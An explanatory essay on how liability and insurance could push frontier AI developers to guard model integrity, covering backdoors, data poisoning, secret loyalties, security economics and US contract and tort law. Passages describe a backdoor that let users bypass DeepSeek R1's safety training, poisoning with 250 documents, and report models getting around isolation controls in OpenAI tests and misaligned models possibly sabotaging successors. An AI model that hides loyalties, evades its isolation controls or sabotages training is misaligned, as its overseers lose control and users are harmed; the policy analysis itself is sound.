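# Liability and insurance as incentives for frontier AI developers to protect the integrity of their models

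## The basic ideas of model integrity, liability and insurance

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model has integrity if nobody has secretly or improperly altered its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), the data it learned from, or the systems that train and run it. Protecting that integrity costs the developer money, while much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. Legal liability and insurance are two ways to make the developer pay for that harm.

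Suppose someone tampers with a popular coding model. The model passes its tests, goes on sale, and writes code for thousands of firms over nine months. Most of the code is fine, but the model occasionally leaves a small flaw in the kinds of software the attacker cares about, and each flaw looks like an ordinary programming mistake. The attacker uses these flaws to get into banks and government offices. When the developer discovers the tampering, nobody can tell which of the code written since the release is safe. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), opens with a longer version of this scenario, in which Chinese intelligence operatives poison a coding agent's training data in 2028 and American companies and agencies end up rewriting years of software.

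Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the attacker in this story breached only integrity. If the attacker had copied the weights, the developer would have lost a secret, which is a breach of confidentiality, but customers would still have had the model it meant to sell them. An attack that knocked out the servers would have breached availability, and every customer would have noticed within minutes. After a breach of integrity, the service can keep running and customers can remain satisfied with it.

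In practice the categories overlap, since an intruder who can read the weights may also be able to replace them. But a defence against theft does not cover all tampering. Banerjee pointed out in an earlier essay that an outsider can poison public text that a developer later collects for training, without entering the developer's systems. The best-known measure of developers' security, a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, mainly concerns the theft of weights. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, which is enough against criminals but not against a capable state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments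 without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no equivalent scale for integrity.

### Sabotage and subversion

Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee compares it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Developers measure performance constantly, so they have a fair chance of noticing sabotage, although an attack could in principle degrade a model's real work without lowering its test scores.

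Subversion makes a model serve the attacker's purposes while it still performs well. The coding model in the story, for example, is still an excellent coder. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between subversion by planted bias, backdoor and secret loyalty.

A planted bias slants a model's answers generally, for instance towards one government's account of events. Because it shows up in ordinary use, evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. Few successful attacks have been documented. Banerjee investigated the Pravda network, roughly 150 Russian websites with millions of articles written to attract AI developers' web crawlers, and found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed any model's behaviour.

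A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, such as a particular phrase or a sign that the model is working for a particular customer. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. Attackers face a trade-off between keeping a backdoor hidden and reaching many victims. Banerjee criticises his own scenario on this ground, because testing before release would probably have revealed a backdoor that activates in every American codebase. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide but reaches far fewer victims.

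At least one commercial model has had a backdoor, though accounts of how it got there differ. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safety training. In an earlier essay, Banerjee writes that a different model, xAI's Grok 4, picked up a similar trigger from Pliny's posts on the social network X. He calls that an accident and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning repositories. In either account, the developer did not approve the change, and an unintended backdoor exposes customers as much as a deliberate one.

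A secret loyalty is a disposition, planted in a model, to serve someone's interests while concealing this from the developer or users. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the beneficiary the principal, and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which simple secret loyalties were trained into test models of three sizes. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a more advanced form, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations without waiting for a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked this ability, but expected later ones to acquire it soon.

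### Who might tamper with a model

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely culprits. States have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging one another's technology, and they hold back mostly because they fear the victim will identify them.

Insiders come next. An employee may act from conviction, from a grievance or for a foreign intelligence service, and already knows where the monitoring is weak. Senior executives can often also override security controls and pass off unusual access as company business. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown hacking techniques, the top two groups in Banerjee and Aarne's ranking, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

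Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist organisations, but expect them to use crude methods and have a lower chance of success. They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. That judgement is about motive and could change. They mention a scheme in which someone biases a model that investors rely on and trades ahead of its advice, though they doubt that it would pay. Access is easier to gain than it might seem. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), though altering a model unnoticed would take more than breaking in.

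The last culprit is an AI system whose goals differ from its developer's. Developers increasingly use their models to write code and do research, so a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this as a pathway to catastrophe, along with models leaving backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports that its own models have already gotten around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, during internal security tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an "incidental corruption of the training pipeline" among the results. Neither account suggests that the models were trying to plant anything in a successor.

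### What integrity spending buys

Integrity spending is what a developer pays to prevent, detect and repair tampering. Most of it goes on a handful of measures.

- Access controls limit who, and which automated accounts, can reach the weights and training data. Stricter versions require several people to approve a change to a dataset or the release of a model.
- Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and what the developer did to it afterwards. They help investigators trace a fault, provided that nobody can quietly edit the records.
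- Signed checkpoints protect saved copies of the model. The developer computes a short fingerprint from the weights, signs it cryptographically, and later checks that the model serving customers still has the same fingerprint. This catches an attacker who swaps the model for a doctored one. It does nothing about poison that entered before the signing, and it works poorly during training, when the weights change at every step.
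- Insider-threat programmes vet staff and watch for unusual behaviour. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that monitor its own employees, reports Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic's stock-market filing warns of job applicants with false identities.
- Model audits look for tampering in the finished product. Black-box audits put questions to the model and study its answers, while white-box audits examine the weights and internal activity directly.
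- Monitoring in use, which researchers call AI control, starts from the assumption that a model may be compromised despite everything else, and so restricts what it can do and blocks suspicious actions.

Besides spending money, developers who protect the integrity of their models face what Banerjee and Aarne call productivity taxes: researchers wait for approvals, teams cannot see one another's work, and a full record of every training step would strain the developer's storage.

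No developer appears to have published what it spends on protecting model integrity. Two sums reported in the news are for other purposes. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reports the cost of bodyguards for Anthropic's chief executive. The pledge described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) is for defending critical US services, such as utilities, and not OpenAI's own models. The closest available measure of effort is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a drive that began in April 2026. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic does not say how much of that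 work protected integrity rather than customer data or uptime.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts will often be unable to hold the culprit in a tampering case liable, because it may be a foreign state, a person nobody can identify, or a piece of software. Someone who has lost money will therefore seek compensation from the developer. Damages are a court-ordered payment meant to put the victim in the financial position they would have been in without the wrong. What the victim has to prove depends on the liability rule.

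Under negligence the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the loss. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in 1947, in the case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Courts rarely do the sum openly. They look at what others in the industry do, at published standards and at what expert witnesses tell them.

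Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The victim still has to show that the model caused the loss and, in product liability claims, usually that the product was defective.

Suppose a developer's model would do $80 million of damage to other people if it were compromised. The chance of a compromise is 2% a year, and a better system of signed checkpoints and audits would cut it to 1% at a cost of $0.5 million a year. Reasonable care requires this precaution, because it prevents an average of $0.8 million of harm a year (1% of $80 million) for $0.5 million.

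| Rule and choice | Developer's average yearly cost | Average yearly harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no precaution | $1.6 million | nothing |
| Negligence, with precaution | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Strict liability, no precaution | $1.6 million | nothing |
| Strict liability, with precaution | $1.3 million | nothing |

Both rules make the precaution worth buying. Under negligence, though, a developer that takes it owes nothing if the remaining 1% risk leads to harm, and the victims bear the loss. The rules also differ over precautions that no court would think to require, such as a new auditing technique known only inside the company. A strictly liable developer gains from using the technique whenever it costs less than the damages it saves, while a developer liable only for negligence gains nothing in court by exceeding the standard. These calculations assume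 that victims discover the tampering, prove their case and find a defendant able to pay.

### How a liability policy works

A liability policy moves part of that cost to an insurer. The developer pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer agrees to pay damages the developer owes to others, and often its legal fees. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the developer pays itself. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy doesn't cover.

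Suppose the same developer is strictly liable and buys a policy with a $5 million deductible and a limit of $50 million above it. The model is then compromised, causing the $80 million of damage. The developer pays the first $5 million and the last $25 million, or $30 million in total, and the insurer pays the $50 million in between. If the policy excludes attacks by foreign states, as many cyber policies now do in some form, and a foreign state was responsible, the insurer may pay nothing, leaving the developer to pay the full $80 million.

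How the insurer sets the premium affects how much care the developer takes. At a 2% chance of a claim, the insurer expects to pay out an average of $1 million a year, and it charges $1.3 million after adding 30% for expenses and profit. If it charges the same whether or not the developer takes the precaution, the precaution saves the developer only its own share of the risk, which is 1% of $30 million, or $0.3 million a year. The precaution costs $0.5 million, so the developer drops it. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. If the insurer can verify the precaution and halves the premium to $0.65 million, the developer saves $0.95 million in total and keeps the precaution.

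## Why a developer may spend less than society would want

A developer that drops a precaution because its insurer will pay is acting sensibly from its own point of view. Economists explain much of the world's poor computer security in the same way. In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson helped found the field of security economics with *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

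### Harm that falls on others

Anderson expects problems when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. One of his examples comes from Varian. Around 2000, attackers were taking over home computers to flood large websites with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. The damage to Amazon is an external cost, meaning harm that a party's choices cause to others and that the party does not pay for. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic jams.

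Companies can be tempted to spend too little on security when others would bear most of the losses. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) describes electricity companies that saved money by running their control systems on ordinary internet technology, which made attacks easier. If an attack causes a long blackout, the company loses some revenue, but the homes and businesses without power lose far more.

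Similarly, the developer of a tampered coding model has to investigate, retrain the model and placate its customers, but the banks and government offices that used the code have to deal with the break-ins and rewrite their software. Some of the loss also reaches depositors who have never heard of the model. An outage, by contrast, cuts the developer's own revenue at once, which is why Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives already protect availability well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. All three conditions apply when attackers exploit a subtle flaw in a bank's software months after a coding model wrote it.

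Losses to customers need not be external if customers can judge the risk of tampering. A customer who knew that a model carried a 3% risk would pay less for it, which would reduce the developer's revenue. The price would still not reflect losses to strangers.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Buyers mostly can't tell how secure a product is. Anderson illustrates the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. A town has 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which and buyers don't. Buyers who expect an even chance of a good car will offer $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thinks the same thing happens with security products. Buyers won't pay extra for protection they can't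 verify, so sellers have little reason to provide it.

Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* (2007) that security can be "even worse than a lemons market", because often the seller doesn't know how secure the product is either. Model integrity is close to this case. A buyer can quickly compare two models' prices, speed and test scores, but has no comparable test for backdoors. The developer may not know much more than the buyer, since black-box audits mostly missed even simple secret loyalties in test models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* accepts that market pressure might correct a loyalty that a developer openly documents, but secret loyalties are designed to escape that pressure.

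A careful developer could try to prove its care to buyers. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a theoretical study from the Bank of Canada, clients cannot observe what a firm spends on security, and firms try to signal it to attract them, but they still spend too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits, certificates and verified provenance records are useful signals because they are costly to fake. Signals that are cheap to fake can mislead buyers. Anderson and Moore cite research by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

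Moore cautions that poor information doesn't by itself prove that total spending is too low. It may instead lead firms to spend on the wrong defences. A developer might spend generously on the privacy certificates that corporate customers ask for, and very little on finding out whether someone has poisoned its training data.

Even customers who could see a model's safety might not reward the developer fully for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a developer that supplies one model to several competing firms. The developer pays for safety before it bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms keep part of the benefit, so the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally leads the firms themselves to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The analysis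 covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Still, it is the developer that may underinvest, and integrity depends heavily on work that only the developer can do, such as controlling who can change the weights.

### Research that competitors share

Some protection benefits people who did nothing to provide it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats reliability as a public good and distinguishes three cases by how individual efforts combine. Under total effort, everyone's contributions add up, as when many people test the same program. The person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work, and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, the least careful participant determines the result. Anderson and Moore give the example of an island where each family builds its own stretch of the flood defences, so everyone's protection depends on the laziest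 family. Under best effort, only the strongest contribution counts, as when a single defensive shot is enough to stop a missile aimed at a city.

Research on detecting backdoors is close to the best-effort case. Once one developer invents and publishes a good audit, its competitors can use it for little more than the cost of running it. Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay for the research. A developer could keep its method secret, but then other companies' customers would go without its protection.

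Free riding is clearly not total, since Anthropic researchers, for example, published their backdoor experiment, which helps every competitor. Publishing can attract staff and goodwill, which partly repays the cost. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless judge that all four kinds of defence they examine, from securing infrastructure to monitoring models in use, remain significantly underdeveloped. They doubt that market incentives alone will get the missing work funded. This is an expert judgement, and they do not estimate the funding shortfall.

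Within a single developer, security probably depends more on the least careful team. One careless team with access to the training data can let in poisoned data that every other team worked to keep out. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire fewer but better programmers and more testers. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to let fewer people change the training data and have more people check the result.

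### Races for market share

Anderson lists three features of information industries that favour a single dominant company. A product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it costly to switch. Where these features are strong, a company gains more from releasing its product early than from making it secure. Anderson calls it "perfectly rational behaviour" to ship a product early and get it right by version 3. Anderson and Moore add that a company building a new platform has to please the developers who write applications for it, and strong security makes their work harder. Once the company dominates the market, it often adds security, partly to make it harder for customers to leave.

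The first copy of a frontier AI model is certainly expensive to produce. It is less clear that customers are locked in, because many can move their software from one developer's model to another's with modest effort. Integrity measures take time as well as money. A thorough audit has to happen between the end of training and the release, when a competitor may be about to launch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives delay for extra testing as an example of how a cautious developer can lose market share.

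*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the distortion from this race is most serious for catastrophic accidents that hurt people outside the product's market. It finds far less evidence that developers take too little care to prevent ordinary product accidents. A compromised model could cause either kind of harm. It might give one company faulty code or help a foreign state shut down a power grid.

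### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on security if it cares only about its own losses. They start with the probability t of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and the loss λ from a successful attack. Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL, where L = tλ.

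The company then spends an amount z, which lowers the chance of success from v to S(z). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum removes it entirely. The simplest of the formulas they consider is

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how productive the spending is. When αz equals 1, the company has halved its risk. To halve it again, it must spend three times as much in total.

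The company's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

(v − S(z))L − z

The best z is the point where one more dollar of spending avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. Differentiating the net benefit with respect to z and setting the result to zero gives

vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1

Multiplying out and taking the square root gives αz + 1 = √(vαL), and therefore

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

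If vαL is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent avoids less than a dollar of loss, so the company should spend nothing. Otherwise, spending rises roughly with the square root of L, so a company facing four times the loss spends about twice as much, or somewhat more.

L includes only the company's own losses, so harm to anyone else does not affect z unless the company has to pay for it.

### An invented example

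The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's model has a 10% chance of compromise if the developer spends nothing extra on integrity (v = 0.1, treating an attack as certain). Let α be 0.1 per $1 million, so that the first $10 million of extra spending halves the risk. A compromise would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion.

If the developer counts only its own $1 billion of harm, vαL is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10. The square root of 10 is 3.16, so the developer spends $21.6 million. If it counted all $10 billion of harm, vαL would be 100, its square root would be 10, and the best amount to spend would be $90 million.

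| | Developer counts its own harm | All harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity spending | $21.6 million | $90 million |
| Remaining chance of compromise | 3.2% | 1% |
| Expected harm to the developer | $31.6 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm to others | $284.6 million | $90 million |
| Spending plus all expected harm | $338 million | $190 million |

The underinvestment gap is $68.4 million, the difference between what the developer spends and what it would spend if it bore all the harm. When the developer is spending $21.6 million, one more dollar would save it one dollar and save other people nine dollars. If it raised its spending to $90 million, it would be about $47 million worse off and everyone else would be about $195 million better off. Liability would narrow the gap by making the developer pay for some of the $9 billion in harm to others, and insurance could narrow it by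 charging the developer for the risk that remains.

The result is sensitive to α, which nobody has measured for model integrity. If the available defences were a tenth as productive (α = 0.01), the developer would spend nothing, while the best amount for society would be $216 million. Poor tools can therefore widen the gap between what the developer spends and what society would want, and developers have little reason to pay for better tools if competitors will benefit from them too.

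### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss (1/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms). For the simple formula above, the limit is 25%, and the invented developer spends 21.6% of its own expected loss of $100 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later article on the model, restates the 37% limit.

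In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended the model to include harm to others. They found that counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected harm to others. In the example, that expected harm is $900 million before any spending, and counting it raises the best level of spending by $68.4 million, which is 7.6% of the harm.

The 37% limit doesn't hold for every way in which spending might reduce risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples and constructs others that stay closer to the original assumptions. Suppose a company could remove a threat completely by spending as much as the whole expected loss, and the remaining risk is proportional to the square of the spending still needed to remove it. The company should then spend half of the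 expected loss, which leaves a quarter of the original risk. Willemson shows that even when all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions are met, the best amount to spend can be as close to 50% of the expected loss as one likes. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%.

So the 37% rule is a poor guide to how large an integrity budget should be. The case that the gap exists is stronger. Gordon and Loeb show that, under their general assumptions, a company that spends anything should spend more when L rises. A developer that ignores harm to others will therefore spend too little whichever of these formulas is right, unless some other incentive makes up the difference.

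In the second family of formulas, protecting something very exposed is so expensive that it isn't worth trying. With a potential loss of $400,000 and a typical value of α, Gordon and Loeb find that the company should spend nothing when v is below about 10% or above about 70%. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains on text from the open internet, where anyone can publish, may reasonably decide that vetting every page is hopeless and spend the money on checking the finished model instead.

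Gordon and Loeb also say that their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets. It assumes that a company cares only about average losses, that the probability of attack is fixed, and that spending can rise in small increments. Some integrity measures require a large expense all at once, such as rebuilding a training system so that no single employee can change the data. The probability of attack doesn't stay fixed either, because a state that finds one method of attack blocked will look for another.

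### Reasons to be careful anyway

Developers already have strong reasons of their own to avoid a compromised model. A developer that finds its flagship model poisoned may have to discard it and train another, losing months of sales and the money it spent on computing. Customers may also leave. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies have reputational reasons to protect integrity, and share prices offer some evidence that reputation matters. Moore cites a study by Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, who found that companies' shares fell after they reported privacy breaches, although Anderson and Moore describe the early results as a fall followed by an eventual recovery.

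Companies have also made large security efforts without lawsuits forcing them to. Moore points out that Microsoft invested heavily in the security of Windows with no threat of liability, even though this caused long delays to Windows Vista. Microsoft already dominated its market by then, which made the delays easier to accept. Market dominance explains less in Anthropic's case, because the company was competing hard when it put most new features on hold for its 2026 security drive.

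These incentives would close the gap only if the developer's own loss were about as large as everyone's losses combined. If departing customers raised the hypothetical developer's loss from $1 billion to $5 billion, it would spend $60.7 million. The best amount for society would remain $90 million if those customers moved to equally good competitors, because their departure would cost society almost nothing. The gap would then shrink by more than half, to $29.3 million. It would vanish at a private loss of $10 billion, and above that the developer would spend too much.

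A compromise also has to be discovered before it can hurt a developer's reputation. Data leaks often become public because the law requires the company to announce them or because the stolen records turn up for sale, but a well-hidden backdoor may never be discovered. The cost of retraining gives a developer good reason to keep poisoned data out of a training run, but after the run it discourages a thorough search for backdoors, since finding one could mean discarding the model.

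### What would measure the gap

The hypothetical example uses five numbers, none of which is publicly known for a real developer. The first is how much the developer spends on integrity alone. Developers could report this figure, but they would first have to agree on what counts as integrity spending.

Experiments could estimate how productive that spending is. Testers could plant backdoors in copies of a model or in samples of training data, give audit teams different budgets, and record how many backdoors each team finds. This would give a rough value of α for detection, at least against the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

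The chance of compromise is harder to estimate. Moore explains that banks under-report attacks for fear of frightening customers away from online services, and other businesses do so for fear of hurting their share price. Banerjee adds that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, so a count of known cases will be too low. Confidential reports of failed and partly successful attempts would help by showing how often attackers try and how far they get.

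The last two numbers are the developer's own loss and everyone else's. Estimating them would require detailed records of what the developer, its customers and outsiders each lost in actual incidents. Guesses from people with a commercial interest are a poor substitute. For example, according to Moore, AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress in 2009 that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. That would have been about 7% of the US economy, and more than the revenue of the whole IT industry.

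## Who bears the costs of a compromised model today

Nobody has yet had to divide the losses from a seriously compromised frontier model, but contracts and existing law already largely determine who would pay. They tend to leave each loss with whoever suffers it first.

Suppose a bank used the tampered coding model to write its mobile app. The bank is a business customer that pays the developer under a contract. Its depositors are end users, as is anyone who talks to a developer's chatbot directly. A shop that can't take card payments while the bank repairs its systems is a stranger to the developer. The developer pays to investigate the tampering and retrain the model, and is unlikely to recover anything from the attacker.

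### What business customers can recover

The bank would first seek compensation under its contract, but developers' standard contracts provide little. Under the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2023 and 2025, each company supplies its models "as is", apart from a few stated promises. One of OpenAI's promises was that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and the bank could argue that a model with a backdoor breaks that promise. But both companies' terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally cap liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that had paid $1 million for a year's use of the model could recover about $1 million at most, even if it had lost $200 million.

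The liability cap depends on fees, so the developer's exposure doesn't grow with the damage. In the terms of the Gordon–Loeb model, each customer adds at most a year's fees to the loss that the developer has reason to prevent.

Developers accept more liability for copyright claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues the customer because the model or its training data infringes intellectual property. Anthropic's commercial terms exempt this indemnity from the liability cap. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, published in October 2026, discloses to investors that the company has uncapped indemnities. A copyright indemnity wouldn't help a bank whose depositors sue it over a backdoor, but it does show that developers will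 accept open-ended exposure when buyers are worried enough. Both companies announced their indemnities in late 2023, when authors and artists were suing AI companies and business customers feared they would be sued next.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. Customers might one day bargain for similar protection against tampering. Large customers can already negotiate their own terms but rarely publish them, so the standard contracts may understate what these customers could recover.

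Customers can also have to indemnify the developer. OpenAI's 2023 business terms required customers to cover claims arising from the applications they built with its models. If the shop sued OpenAI over the bank's app, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from the bank, and the bank would respond that the fault lay in the model. Terms can also shift responsibility to another supplier. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, a school can connect features made by other companies, but "Anthropic is not responsible for them". A school harmed through a tampered add-on would have to seek compensation from whoever made it.

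Courts don't always enforce these limits. Many American states won't apply a cap when the seller was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. California's Civil Code also bars companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. This rule could matter if a senior executive planted a secret loyalty in a model, because a court might treat the executive's act as the company's own. It would matter much less if a foreign state had broken in.

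Anthropic says its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, may be able to delete a customer's data or move its money. The prospectus also leaves open when an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it. If a compromised agent signed a bad contract on the bank's behalf, the bank might have to honour it.

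### What end users can recover

People who use a chatbot directly also have a contract, with an even lower liability cap. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same formula with six months of payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover at most $100. OpenAI also required most American users to give up the right to join a class action and to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court that few people would go through for $100.

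The bank's depositors have no contract with the developer, but many of them would still get their money back. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50. The bank absorbs the rest and can then try to recover it from the developer, up to the cap on the developer's liability. Banking is unusual in this respect. If a biased model unfairly screened out a job applicant, for instance, the applicant would have to prove a breach of discrimination law.

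The law on agents is especially unclear. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But according to Free Press Journal, he also questioned whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. Users of a secretly compromised model would usually be innocent in this sense.

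### What strangers can recover

The shop has no contract with the developer, so it depends on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. But American courts mostly refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

The California Supreme Court explained the rule in the 2019 *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. A leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles had driven thousands of families from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income through negligence claims. It saw no workable way to separate them from everyone else who had lost money, such as their suppliers and employees. A bank failure caused by a tampered model would raise the same difficulty,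 probably on a larger scale.

In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer must rely on its contract when a defective product damages only itself. Most states follow a similar rule, so the bank couldn't easily avoid the cap by suing for negligence. The exceptions, for fraud and for some special relationships between the parties, vary by state.

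Someone who suffers physical harm has a better claim. If a sabotaged model corrupted a hospital's software and a patient received the wrong dose, the patient could sue the developer for negligence. The developer would probably argue that the attacker's crime caused the injury. American courts often accept that defence, but they are less likely to do so if the crime was one that reasonable care should have prevented.

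The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue a hacker if they have lost at least $5,000, but the same section bars its use in suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software. The shop could therefore sue the foreign spies under the Act, but it could not use the Act to get around the rule on financial loss and sue the company whose model they tampered with.

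A developer's legal form does not give third parties a claim either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

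People who have never dealt with a company recover far more from it when a statute entitles them to damages without proof of loss. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Most of the authors and publishers had never dealt with Anthropic. US copyright law lets a court award damages within a fixed range for each infringed work, so they didn't need to show how many sales they had lost. No comparable statute covers people harmed by a tampered model.

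### An invented loss of $100 million

This example uses invented figures but the actual rules in the United States. A tampered model causes $100 million of losses. The developer spends $20 million investigating and retraining. A bank that paid $1 million for the model the previous year spends $50 million rewriting its software. Thieves take $10 million from depositors, and shops lose $20 million in profit while the payment system is down.

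| Party | Loss before any compensation | Compensation received or paid | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 million | pays the bank $1 million | $21 million |
| Bank (business customer) | $50 million | receives $1 million, pays depositors $10 million | $59 million |
| Depositors (end users) | $10 million | receive $10 million | close to nothing |
| Shops (strangers) | $20 million | nothing | $20 million |

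Compensation adds only $1 million to the developer's costs. The bank's contracts and the law on bank fraud shift more of the loss than the developer's liability does. The result would change if the bank proved gross negligence or if the harm included injuries. Legal fees would probably exceed the $1 million, since claims like these require expert witnesses and years of argument.

### Whether a model is a product

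Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts haven't decided whether a model is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, before an appeals court considered the question.

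*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models could attract claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn. Anthropic also tells them that its liability could depend on whether courts see AI as a product or a service.

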